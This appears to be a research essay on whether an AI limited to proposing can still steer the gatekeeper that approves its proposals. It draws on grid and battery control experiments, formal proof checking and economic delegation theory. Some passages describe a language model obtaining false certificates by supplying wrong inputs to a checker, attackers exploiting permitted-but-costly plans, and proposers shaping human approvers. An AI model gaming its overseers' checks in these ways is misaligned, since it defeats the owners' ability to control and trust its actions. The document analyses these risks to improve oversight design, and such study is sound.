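# Can an AI that only proposes still steer the gatekeeper that approves?

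## The proposer, the gatekeeper and what counts as influence

One common plan for using a very capable AI safely is to let it only propose, while a separate person or program that it cannot alter decides whether each proposal takes effect. This division is much older than AI. Ministries draft bills and parliaments vote on them; drug companies submit trial results and regulators license the drugs. *From Checker to Forecaster* (2026) describes a line of work in control engineering, known as Simplex, that pairs a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts with a trusted mechanism that can take over from it. Some advocates of fixed gates conclude that the AI's capability then stops mattering to the result. Whether that follows depends on the kind of gate and on what "mattering" means.

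One example comes from electricity grids, which operators adjust all day by raising or lowering generators' output and switching lines in and out. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) presents a checker for a language model that drafts such changes. The model can issue four types of command (change a generator's output, open a line, cut some customers' supply, do nothing) and has no credentials for the equipment. Before a command reaches the equipment, a program applies it to a copy of the grid's current state and solves the power-flow equations for the result. The program then tests whether the grid is still connected, whether every line and generator is within its limits, and whether any cuts to customers' supply stay within an allowed amount. If the command passes, it goes to the equipment. Otherwise it has no effect, and a human operator or a separately certified controller receives the case.

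The language model is the *proposer*: it submits proposals and can approve nothing. The checking program is the *gatekeeper*, or simply the gate. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a British research programme, used "gatekeeper" for an AI that keeps another AI within agreed limits, and named grid balancing as a possible early demonstration. The *owner* is whoever the gatekeeper exists to serve, here the grid company and presumably its customers. The *accepted set* is all the commands the gatekeeper would pass if somebody submitted them, though nobody will ever submit most of them. The *status quo* is what happens after a rejection, which in Rafy's design is that the grid stays as it was.

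### The set-up

Economists have studied this arrangement since the 1970s under the name "delegation". *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) describes a typical case, in which a public regulator can only accept or reject what private firms propose. The model closest to the AI designs is in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010). In that model, the owner decides in advance which projects are permissible and can verify the project the agent picks, but doesn't know which other projects the agent could have picked.

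A little notation covers most of what follows. Let *c* be the proposer's capability and *F*(*c*) the set of proposals that a proposer of that capability can find. More capability adds options and removes none, so *F*(*c*) lies inside *F*(*c*′) whenever *c*′ is larger than *c*. Let *A* be the accepted set and *q* the status quo. The proposer ranks outcomes by a score *u*, the owner by a score *v*. For an AI, *u* need not be a wish of any kind; it is whatever the AI's search in fact maximises. The outcome is then

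*x*(*c*, *u*) = the option with the highest *u* in (*F*(*c*) ∩ *A*) ∪ {*q*}.

Under this formula, the proposer submits the option it ranks highest among those that it can find and the gate will pass, or nothing if it ranks the status quo higher. The formula ignores ties and assumes that the proposer knows what the gate will pass, or can learn it by trying. The gatekeeper does not know *F*(*c*). It sees the one schedule submitted, but not the ten that the proposer set aside. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) explicitly describes this division in its own system for authorising an AI agent's use of software tools, which moves the authority to act outside the model but leaves the model to select the action. Economists use the term "real authority" for effective control over a decision that somebody else formally takes.

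*Influence* is how far the approved outcome changes when the proposer's aims change and the gatekeeper stays the same. We measure it by replacing *u* with another ranking *u*′, holding *c*, *A* and *q* fixed, and comparing the two outcomes. The definition excludes effects that come only from the proposer's skill. If an AI finds a brilliant schedule that any equally skilled proposer would have submitted, whatever its aims, the AI has changed the outcome without having influence in this sense.

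Every option in (*F*(*c*) ∩ *A*) ∪ {*q*} is the favourite of some conceivable proposer. The largest effect that a change of aims can have on the owner is therefore the gap between the best and worst of those options, as scored by *v*. As capability grows, *F*(*c*) only gains members, so this gap can widen but not shrink. It can never exceed the gap between the best and worst options in *A* ∪ {*q*}. For a particular pair of aims, however, the difference can shrink, and it disappears if a wider search finds an option that proposers with either aim would like best.

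### Two claims about a fixed gate

The *bound claim* is that no approved outcome can violate the gate's test, however capable the proposer is. In the notation, *x*(*c*, *u*) belongs to *A* or equals *q*, for every *c* and every *u*. The proof takes one line, because the proposer is choosing from a set that has no other members. Rafy proves the same thing for the grid on three assumptions: every request goes through the checker, the equipment obeys only released commands, and the checker predicts exactly the quantities it tests. Vyas and Stoev (2026) make the claim in *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models*, about a system in which a language model proposes designs and ordinary deterministic code certifies them. The model's capability determines whether the loop reaches a verdict but "never whether a verdict, once produced, can be wrong". "Wrong" here means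 wrong by the code's own equations, and they note that a certificate concerns those equations and not physical reality in full.

Rafy's tests of the grid checker show why that qualification matters in practice. A random source of commands stood in for a compromised language model. In 500 trials it produced 421 unsafe commands, and the checker released none of them. But the labels "safe" and "unsafe" came from the same grid model that the checker used, so, as Rafy points out, this result shows only that the program works as written. Rafy then made the true capacity of every line 20% lower than the checker's figure, and the checker released 30% of the commands that were actually unsafe. The bound claim strictly still held, since every released command met the test as the program computed it, but the simulated lines overloaded.

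The stronger *outcome claim* is that what the gate approves does not depend on the proposer's capability at all, so *x*(*c*, *u*) is the same for every *c*. An example with four options shows that the bound claim can hold while the outcome claim fails. Suppose that a flaw in its training or a planted instruction makes the proposer favour the company that runs one expensive power station. The gate tests physical limits and ignores cost. The figures, in thousands of euros a night, are invented.

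| Option | Gate | Gain to the owner | Gain to the station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present schedule (status quo) | no approval needed | 0 | 0 |
| Use cheaper stations, with the expensive one in paid reserve | accepts | +50 | +10 |
| Run the expensive station all night, within every limit | accepts | −30 | +40 |
| Open a line so that the expensive station must run, which overloads another line | rejects | −200 | +90 |

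A weak proposer finds only the reserve plan and the overload plan. The gate would block the overload plan, so the proposer submits the reserve plan and the owner gains 50. A stronger proposer also finds the all-night plan, which takes a long search because most ways of running that station break some limit. It submits the all-night plan, and the gate correctly passes it. No line overloads in either case, but the all-night plan leaves the owner 30 worse off than if the AI had been switched off.

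A proposer that shares the owner's ranking submits the reserve plan at both levels of capability. Sharing the owner's ranking therefore makes no difference to the outcome when the proposer is weak, but leaves the owner 80 better off when it is strong. Greater capability gave the proposer with different aims more influence, even though the gatekeeper never made an error.

The gate should have tested cost. In this example, a cost test would remove the problem, because the all-night plan would drop out of *A*. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much such a test can achieve. In its experiments, untrusted sources drafted charging schedules for a battery, with a trusted solver in reserve. When the gate tested only physical limits, a plain forecast-based proposer broke none of them, yet its schedules cost 44.5% more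 than the solver's. Adding a second test that capped the extra cost reduced the excess to 0.6%. The researchers also trained an attacker to look for schedules that were permissible but expensive. Its plans cost 57% more than the solver's when executed directly, but the excess was only 1.4% with both tests in place.

The outcome still varied with the proposer when both tests were in place. As Zhou and colleagues improved an artificial proposer step by step from random to near-perfect, the excess cost fell from 3.1% to 0.2%, with no violation at any step. Greater capability helped the owner there because this proposer had no contrary aim. So the outcome claim is false in their system too, though the amounts are small because the gate tests nearly everything a battery owner wants. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) makes a similar distinction in computer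 security terms. "Authorization security" means that no forbidden action is carried out, while "overall safety" also covers harm done through permitted actions. Fixed boundaries are necessary for authorization security but not sufficient for overall safety.

### What can move which gatekeeper

The discussion so far has treated *A* as fixed. A proposer can influence a decision through the proposals it submits, the evidence it supplies with them, and the words it uses to explain them. Choosing proposals works within *A*, but evidence and words, where they have an effect, change *A* itself. The bound claim is then less useful to the owner, because the proposer has helped set the boundary that confines it. How many of these forms of influence work depends on the gatekeeper. *OperAItor* (2026), a framework for running chemical plants, puts different gatekeepers behind the same interface. One of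 its validators is a simulation that projects how the plant would behave, and another is a language model that reviews the supplied evidence against written criteria.

A *mechanical checker* computes a fixed test, as Rafy's does. Words have no effect on it because they are not among its inputs. Evidence has no effect either, provided that the inputs come from somewhere the proposer cannot write to. Designers can easily miss that condition. Vyas and Stoev asked a language model to verify that a pair of orbiting bodies, of 36 and 29 solar masses, had a "chirp mass" (a quantity computed from the two masses) of 50. The true value was 28.1. One version of the checker let the model supply the masses. On this and two similar goals, the model obtained false certificates in 10 of 15 trials by substituting masses that did give the requested figure, so the physics was correct but described the wrong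 system. When the checker took the masses from the original request and derived the answer itself, Vyas and Stoev found no false certificates in 80 adversarial trials. With a checker built that way, the proposer can influence what is approved only through its choice of proposals.

For many decisions no such test exists. *From Checker to Forecaster* deals with strategic plans whose merit only later events reveal, so no program can check them when the gatekeeper has to decide. The gatekeeper must rely on probabilities instead. The ideal gatekeeper is a *rational judge*, who revises probabilities by Bayes' rule without error. The judge's probability for a fact is called the *prior* before the judge sees the evidence and the *posterior* afterwards.

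Suppose that the proposal is a maintenance plan for the coming winter, and that the judge gives it a 60% chance of being sound. The evidence is a stress test that 90% of sound plans pass, and 30% of flawed ones. Of 100 such plans, 60 are sound and 54 of those pass; 40 are flawed and 12 of those pass. A plan that has passed is therefore one of 66, of which 54 are sound. Bayes' rule is the same calculation written with probabilities:

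P(sound | pass) = (0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.54 / 0.66 ≈ 0.82.

Of the 34 plans that fail the test, 6 are sound, so a plan that fails has a posterior probability of about 0.18 of being sound. If the judge approves only plans with at least a 75% chance of being sound, it would reject this plan before the test and approve it after a pass.

The two posteriors, weighted by how often each result occurs, average to 0.60, which is the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, prove that this is the only restriction Bayes' rule places on the spread of posteriors. A test with different pass rates would have produced a different spread and a different chance of approval. Theorists call any such test an *experiment*, meaning that each possible result has a known probability in each state of the world. If the proposer chooses the experiment, it can influence the decision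 through the evidence, even when the judge reasons perfectly and knows who chose the experiment. Words influence a rational judge much less. If a claim takes no effort or sacrifice to make and nobody can check it, it affects the judge's beliefs only to the extent that the speaker's known interests make it informative. A change of phrasing that adds no information has no effect on those beliefs.

The last kind is the *fallible judge*, a human official or an AI model that reads the case and forms an opinion. Proposals and evidence influence this judge as they would a rational one, but the order of the arguments, a confident tone or the choice between two descriptions of the same fact may also influence it. The language-model judge in *OperAItor* is exposed to these effects because every proposal comes with a written justification from the AI that made it. Rafy also mentions in passing that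 repeated suggestions from a machine give human approvers "automation bias", a habit of going along with them. Actual installations can combine several kinds of gatekeeper. When Rafy's mechanical checker rejects a command, the case can go to a human operator, who may be influenced by the proposer's explanation even though it had no effect on the checker's power-flow equations.

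## The case that a fixed gate makes capability irrelevant

Most methods of checking an AI become less reliable as the AI improves. Testers can try only a small share of the possible inputs, and reviewers struggle to judge an argument they could not have written. Some researchers think mathematical proof avoids this problem. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that no system can prove a mathematical falsehood, however intelligent it becomes. A simple program can check a proof step by step, so people can rely on the proof without knowing the aims of the AI that wrote it.

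Tegmark and Omohundro want to apply this to machinery as well as to theorems. In their plan, a DNA synthesiser would not make a sequence, and a drone would not take off, until secure hardware had checked a proof that the action met an agreed safety rule. A hostile AI could submit any request to such a machine, but no valid proof would exist for an action that broke the rule.

### Proof-carrying code

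The plan relies mainly on *proof-carrying code*, which Tegmark and Omohundro trace to George Necula's 1998 thesis. The owner of a computer writes a specification, an exact statement of what any program on that computer must or must not do. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it meets the specification. A checker on the owner's side verifies the proof, and the computer runs the program only if every step is valid.

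Suppose the specification allows a program to write only to memory cells 0 to 99, and the program has a loop that writes to cell *i* on each pass. The proof must show that *i* stays between 0 and 99 on every pass, whatever the input. It might show that *i* starts at 0 and rises by one on each pass, and that the loop stops before *i* reaches 100. A thousand test runs would show only that *i* stayed in range on those runs.

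Someone therefore has to find a suitable algorithm, write the specification, write the code and prove that the code meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro would give nearly all of this work to AI, but they want people to keep control of the specification, which determines the accepted set, with AI helping them notice what they have left out.

The scheme is practical because checking a proof takes far less computation than finding one. In a fully written-out proof, each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. The checker confirms this line by line, so its work grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length. The number of strings that might be a proof grows exponentially with length. With an alphabet of ten symbols, there are 10^100 strings of length 100, but the checker has to read only the one it receives. A good prover does not try them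 all, and greater capability helps it decide where to look. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker of about 300 lines of code for the MetaMath proof system, which can check any proof in standard set theory. The gatekeeper can therefore stay small enough for people to inspect while the proposer becomes much more capable than they are.

### ARIA's gatekeeper programme

The largest attempt to turn this idea into an engineering programme came from ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In the 2024 thesis for its Safeguarded AI programme, Dalrymple argued that testing is weak because an evaluation covers a finite list of questions, and users of the finished system will ask others. Expert attackers find some of the remaining faults, but they cannot try everything either. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covered every plausible starting condition.

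The proposed gatekeeper had three AI components. The first would help experts build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as a power grid, and define safety within it. The second would search for a proof that the AI controlling the grid kept the probability of serious harm below a stated figure. The third would retrain the controller so that such proofs were feasible. Teams of people would audit the mathematical model, and a formally verified program would check the proof. The proof would give a weaker guarantee than one in pure mathematics, because it concerns probabilities and holds only as far as the model is accurate.

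Dalrymple also wanted countries to agree to use very capable AI only behind gatekeepers. They might agree if the programme showed that AI used this way could make the world safe within 15 years and, in the meantime, earn more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would. With those figures, no country in Dalrymple's simplified game-theoretic model would gain by abandoning the agreement alone.

ARIA changed course in two steps. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview ARIA published that November, Dalrymple explained why the agency had cancelled a competition to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and ordinary commercial progress now seemed likely to supply most of the abilities the team would have developed. In May 2026 Dalrymple's successor, Nora Ammann, published a new version of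 the thesis, which moved the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped the goal of a consensus on gatekeepers, because timely international agreement had become "less likely". The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that can withstand cyberattacks. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), a July podcast interview, Dalrymple similarly argues that global coordination around safe uses of AI is no longer plausible, but still regards proof infrastructure as essential.

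These reasons concern timing and politics, and they don't affect the logic of the gatekeeper. Faster AI progress even helps one part of the plan by making proofs easier to find. But a gate restrains only those AIs whose operators install one, so without an agreement it cannot do what Dalrymple first hoped. Ammann also concedes two points that bear on capability. As AI takes over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must still audit. And how much useful work the AI contributes will depend on how aligned and reliable it is, even if nobody has to trust it blindly.

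### A theorem that covers every proposer

The battery experiments by Zhou and colleagues belong to a more general result, which is probably the clearest statement of the case for fixed gates. In their system, an untrusted source drafts several steps at a time. A trusted verifier simulates the draft and cuts it off before the first step that would break a hard limit. A cost test may then shorten it further. The system carries out whatever remains, and if nothing remains, it takes one step from a trusted solver.

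Zhou and colleagues state three assumptions:

1. In every state that the system can reach, the trusted solver can supply an action that the verifier passes.
2. The system's estimate of the remaining cost is wrong by at most a fixed amount, ε, at the points where accepted drafts begin and end.
3. The proposer may be anything at all, including an attacker.

The safety result is that every action the system carries out respects the hard limits, whichever proposer is used. The proof needs only the first assumption about the trusted parts. Each action comes either from the draft, in which case the verifier has passed it, or from the solver. If the verifier rejects the draft at its first step, the solver supplies an action, which is assumed to exist and which the verifier also checks. The system never carries out an unchecked action, so the proof doesn't depend on the proposer's skill or aims.

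The verifier must be exact for this to work. If it relied on an estimated safety score that could be wrong by up to ε, it might pass an action whose true score fell short of the limit by less than ε. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep the test of hard limits separate from the test of cost, which does rely on an estimate.

The cost test works like a budget. Let *R* be the estimated cost of letting the solver finish the job from the present state. The system accepts a draft only if

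cost of the draft + *R* afterwards ≤ *R* now + τ × *R* now,

where τ is a small allowance. If finishing the day would cost €100 and τ is 4%, the limit is €104. A four-hour draft that costs €30 and leaves an estimated €73 to pay comes to €103, so it passes. If it left €76 to pay, the total would be €106, and the system would try a shorter part of the same draft.

Rearranging the test shows that each accepted draft costs at most the fall in *R* plus its allowance. Over a day, the falls in *R* add up to the €100 that the solver would have spent, because *R* starts at 100 and ends at zero. The day's total can therefore exceed €100 by at most the sum of the allowances. If the system accepts one more draft when €73 remains, and the solver does the rest, the excess is at most 4% of 100 plus 4% of 73, or €6.92. When the estimates are imperfect, each accepted draft adds at most a further (2 + τ)ε.

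Zhou and colleagues tested the system on a battery serving household demand, on heating and cooling for a group of buildings, and on "unit commitment", which means deciding which power stations to run and when. The drafts came from simple forecasts, trained neural networks, purpose-built attackers and six language models not specially trained for the task. When the system executed drafts directly, the language model Gemma-4-12B broke a hard limit in 98% of its battery runs, and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B did so in every run. With the gate in place, no source of drafts caused any violations.

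An attacker with full knowledge of the verifier did no better. Its plans broke a limit in every run on both the battery and the power stations when executed directly. The gate accepted none of them, so the system relied entirely on the solver. This slowed the system, which is meant to avoid calling the slow solver at every step, but it did not cause an unsafe action.

The gate limited costs less reliably than it prevented safety violations. The attacker described earlier, which Zhou and colleagues trained to raise the battery's costs, raised them only slightly, and 99% of its accepted drafts stayed within the certified bound. On the power-station problem, however, an attacker whose drafts could be arbitrarily costly used up the entire nominal budget, though it still broke no hard limit. The safety guarantee therefore deserves more trust than the cost guarantee, because it follows from an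 exact check, whereas the cost guarantee depends on estimates that an attacker can push into unfamiliar cases.

The choice of language model also affected what the system did. With the gate in place, excess cost on the battery ranged from 2.0% to 9.4% across the six models. Gemma-4-E4B, which had broken limits in every direct run, had the lowest excess cost, probably because the solver replaced so many of its steps. On the power-station problem, a language model's drafts made the average run 2.96 times as fast as using the solver throughout. Zhou and colleagues write that "the more capable the untrusted source, the faster the certified system", so by their account capability affects speed but not the guarantees.

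The theorem's first assumption is that a trusted program can already do the job safely from any state the system can reach. Battery scheduling has such a program, and the AI mostly saves computing time. Many of the tasks that people want very capable AI to do have no such program, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics can manage without one, because rejecting a bad proof does no damage. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing *formal proofs*. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines these as proofs checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic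 rules of logic.

Nobody could have read 17 million lines by the following day. But by then, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain the language and its main mathematical library had certified the proof as correct. Their confidence rested on three kinds of computer check:

- **Compilation.** Dozens of people compiled the whole library without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
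- **Comparison.** Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib, the main library, states it.
- **Logic.** Several separately written checkers, including Lean's own, accepted the proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows how quick the last check was. The proof had 175,187 files and assumed only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker took about 28 minutes to check the full export on 80 processor threads, and another took just over three minutes on 64. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose AI had helped to find the proof. That connection matters much less here than it would with a human referee, where it would be a serious worry, because Sutherland published the files and anyone with a large enough computer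 can repeat the checks.

A checker can contain mistakes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions that Lean once had a "soundness bug", a kind of error that can let a false proof through. The Lean and Mathlib communities dealt with this risk by using several checkers written in different programming languages. For two of these checkers, somebody has formally proved that no false proof can get through, assuming that standard set theory is sound. The checks also ran on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered.

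People still had to check that the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Xena shows how easily a statement can go wrong. A natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and any *n* of at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would notice that mistake when every attempted proof failed. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because a proof of it will pass. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who knew only that "the code checks" could easily have concluded that the main theorem had been verified.

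For the Riemann hypothesis this risk was small. The formal statement takes a couple of lines and says that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, with the point 1 excluded. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported formalising a statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year before the proof appeared, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the library's version. The proposer therefore did not help decide what counted as success. The risk is greater for other results, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which an AI system has also proved. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and in mid-November Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups among them.

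This is the best case for the fixed gate because every member of the accepted set is a valid proof of the same statement. The proofs are all equally useful to an owner who wants to know only whether the hypothesis is true, and an AI with strange aims could have done little except choose an ugly proof or withhold one. Influence, in the sense defined earlier, almost disappears. Capability still mattered, though, because a weaker AI would have left the gate with nothing to approve. The outcome claim therefore fails even here, in a way the owner should welcome. An owner who also wants to understand the proof must wait. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers a 265-page draft guide for human readers, but it still leaves thirteen intermediate statements without a full written proof.

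### From a fixed verdict to a fixed outcome

Advocates often state the case more broadly than these results allow. *The Gate Stands Outside*, an essay signed by the company Steward and Sync, carries the heading "Capability Is Irrelevant to Authorization". The company is promoting an architecture that the essay's writer is building, so it has an interest in a memorable slogan. The company argues that a gate on a separate machine tests each candidate against a fixed mathematical policy, and that the test gets no harder when a more capable model produced the candidate, because the gate ignores where the candidate came from. On this view, governance is no longer a race between the AI and its evaluator.

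The slogan is correct in the narrow sense that a deterministic gate gives two proposers the same answer if they submit the same candidate. But more capable proposers will generally find different candidates to submit, and the argument does not address that. The design described in the essay even guards against this by withholding the gate's reasons for a rejection, so that the AI cannot learn to satisfy the letter of the policy while missing its intent. That precaution would be pointless if the proposer's abilities did not affect what gets approved.

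The theorem from Zhou and colleagues proves the bound claim for the hard limits if the verifier tests them exactly and a trusted solver can always supply an action that passes. It does not prove the outcome claim. A separate cost result limits how much worse the outcome can be than the solver's if the cost estimates are accurate enough, but the outcome can still depend on the proposer within that limit.

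## The case that choosing the proposals is power

Economists and political scientists have found two reasons to think that a party that can only propose can still achieve a lot. In a firm, the person who approves a proposal often knows too little about the alternatives to do anything but agree. In a referendum, voters may fully understand a proposal and still accept more than they want, because rejection would leave them no better off.

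### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modeled how someone with the right to make a decision can lose control over it. An owner can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look identical until somebody investigates them, and some are so bad that nobody wants to choose blindly. The owner investigates and, with probability *E*, learns what every project is worth. The proposer investigates separately and succeeds with probability *e*. The owner always makes the final decision, and so is the gatekeeper.

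If the owner's investigation succeeds, the owner picks the best project. If both investigations fail, nothing happens. If only the proposer knows what the projects are worth, it proposes its own favourite and the owner approves it. The proposer therefore decides in effect with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, although it has no formal authority.

The owner isn't being careless in approving. Aghion and Tirole assume that the proposer's favourite is, on average, worth something to the owner, though less than the owner's own favourite would be. If the owner's favourite is worth *B* and the proposer's is worth α*B* to the owner on average, with α between 0 and 1, then before the cost of investigating the owner expects

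*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α*B*.

Suppose that *B* is 100, α is one half, and the owner's investigation succeeds 40% of the time. If the proposer's investigation succeeds 50% of the time, the proposer decides in 30% of cases and the owner expects 55. If a more capable proposer succeeds 90% of the time, it decides in 54% of cases and the owner expects 67. The owner then has less reason to investigate, because the proposer will usually find something acceptable. If the owner's success rate therefore falls to 20%, the proposer decides in 72% of cases. The owner now expects 56, but puts less effort into investigating.

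So in this model, a more capable proposer takes over more of the decisions, and the owner is better off. That conclusion depends on α being positive. An owner who knew that the proposer's favourites did harm on average would stop approving them. The danger arises when an owner wrongly believes that α is positive and investigates too rarely to find out.

Aghion and Tirole also show how working conditions can shift real authority without changing the formal rules. A superior with many subordinates looks less closely at each one's proposals. Deadlines have a similar effect. For example, outside members of a thesis jury who do no work until the thesis arrives usually have to accept it. Both conditions are likely wherever an AI produces proposals faster than people can study them. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats human approval as substantive only if the approver can inspect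 the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation in practice. Otherwise, approval risks becoming "ceremonial".

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the idea to companies that buy AI systems to advise on decisions. If a system proposes the options and describes their trade-offs, it "can acquire real authority even if managers retain formal sign-off". Managers want help sorting cases, generating options and summarising long documents, and a system that does those jobs also determines much of what the managers know when they decide.

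Park adds that some of this authority may belong to the vendor. A vendor's training limits which recommendations its model will make, and a customer's instructions can only move the model within those limits. Park tested this on 20 business dilemmas, each with two options, by changing the circumstances to see whether the recommendation changed. Meta's Llama became much less flexible after the training that vendors use to instil values such as safety and honesty. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were at least as rigid. Park calculates that reversing a recommendation a model gives 99% of the time takes about three times as large a departure from its normal behaviour as reversing one it gives 90% of the time.

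These experiments measured what the models recommended, not what managers then did. They support the claim that managers will never see some options, but the claim that managers will approve whatever they do see still rests on the older theory.

### Take it or leave it

Real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense disappears once the owner knows everything. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, describe a kind of power that remains even then. They model local referendums on public spending, in which an official proposes a budget and the voters can only accept or reject it. They assume the official, whom they call the "agenda setter", wants the largest budget possible and knows exactly what the voters will accept.

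Suppose the model has a single gatekeeper whose ideal level of spending is 4. It considers equal distances above and below 4 equally bad. The status quo is 0, so rejecting a proposal would leave spending four units from the gatekeeper's ideal. It therefore approves anything from 0 to 8. A proposer that wants as much spending as possible asks for 8 and gets it. The gatekeeper is no better off, because 8 is as far from its ideal as 0 was.

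If the status quo is 3, rejection leaves the gatekeeper only one unit from its ideal of 4. It accepts only proposals from 3 to 5, so the same ambitious proposer gets 5. In general, for a status quo *q* of 4 or less, the gatekeeper accepts any proposal from *q* to 8 − *q*.

| Status quo | Accepted set | Outcome if the proposer wants 4 | Outcome if it wants 6 | Outcome if it wants as much as possible |
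|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 to 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 only | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Only the proposer's aims change across a row, so the differences within a row show its influence. Its aims can move the outcome from 4 to 8 when the status quo is 0, but make no difference when the status quo is 4. The proposer's power comes from the bad status quo. If the status quo is already above 4, no larger proposal will pass, so an ambitious proposer can do no better than leave things as they are.

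A gatekeeper who compares each proposal with the consequences of rejecting it accepts a wider range of proposals as those consequences get worse, unlike a mechanical checker such as Rafy's grid checker, whose limits don't loosen when the present schedule is poor. But this gatekeeper never approves anything it ranks below the status quo, whereas the grid checker in the earlier example passed an all-night plan that cost its owner money. The calculation assumes that the proposer knows the gatekeeper's limit, which it may not if the gatekeeper keeps its standards private, and that the proposer cannot also move the limit by persuasion.

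Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the result with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis suggests that, if a new bridge is worth building, its best size does not depend on the condition of the old one. But the worse the old bridge is, the more money the department can get voters to approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for more than any voter wants to spend.

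Voters can be worse off when officials need their approval for more of the budget. If officials may spend a moderate amount without a vote, rejecting a larger budget still leaves a moderate service. If all spending needs approval, rejection leaves no service, so officials can ask for much more. Romer and Rosenthal therefore doubted the "zero-base" budgeting that members of the United States Congress were then proposing, under which a programme's funding would have to be justified from nothing every few years. They suggested, going beyond their formal results, that the prospect of zero funding would strengthen an agency whose service most legislators could not bear to lose.

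By the same reasoning, the trusted solver in Zhou and colleagues' battery system also protects the owner by ensuring that they lose little when they reject a draft. If the only alternative were a dead battery, the owner would have good reason to accept a much more expensive draft.

### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon offered a good test of the setter model because the status quo varied between school districts for reasons that had little to do with their present schools. Each district could raise a certain amount in tax without a vote, and needed the voters' approval for anything more. Simplifying slightly, Romer and Rosenthal give the rule as

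amount allowed without a vote = base × 1.06^(year − 1916),

where the base depended on what the district had spent in 1916. By 1971 the formula had multiplied the base almost 25 times, so a district with a large base had a substantial budget to fall back on. Many others had nothing. If school officials were using the status quo as a threat, districts with a low fallback should have spent more than similar districts with a high one. If voters were simply getting the budget that the median voter wanted, the fallback should have made no difference.

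*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) summarises two earlier analyses in which taking the fallback into account explained school spending significantly better than the standard median-voter account did. The threat of the fallback was especially strong where it was too low to keep the schools open. Districts seldom had to carry out that threat, but in a few places voters rejected the budget and the schools closed for several months.

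The officials were less well informed than those in the simple model. Of 111 districts that held budget votes in 1971, 69 passed a budget at the first attempt, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth. Officials who knew exactly what voters would accept would not have lost 42 first votes. Some of those defeats may have been gambles, since officials who can try again have a reason to open with an ambitious budget, hope for a favourable turnout, and ask for less if it fails.

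Ladha and colleagues estimated equations for the budget and the vote in each of the first three rounds. Their results supported the setter model, but they found no sign that officials learned from a defeat. They also found that voters overlooked part of the aid that districts received from the state. Voters therefore believed that rejection would be worse than it really was, which strengthened the officials' position, because a proposer's power depends on the status quo as the gatekeeper perceives it.

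*Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* reports a similar pattern for Oregon school districts that held votes between 1981 and 1986. Large districts relied on inadequate fallback budgets and the implied threat of closing schools to obtain more spending than voters wanted.

Oregon then changed the fallback. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters rejected its budget kept at least the previous year's spending in cash terms, under a rule known as the "safety net". Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) used this change to test the theory again in *The twilight of the setter?* and found that the safety net "sharply limited" officials' ability to use the fallback as a threat to win approval for relatively large budgets. This evidence is more convincing than a comparison between districts alone because the rule changed while the districts stayed the same, though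 other things may also have changed in Oregon in those years.

The numerical example suggests that the safety net worked by taking away the official's next threat, but that it doesn't undo what earlier threats achieved. If last year's budget was 3, the most an ambitious official can get this year falls from 8 to 5. But if the official had already won a budget of 8, the safety net protects it, because rejection leaves 8 in place until inflation wears it down.

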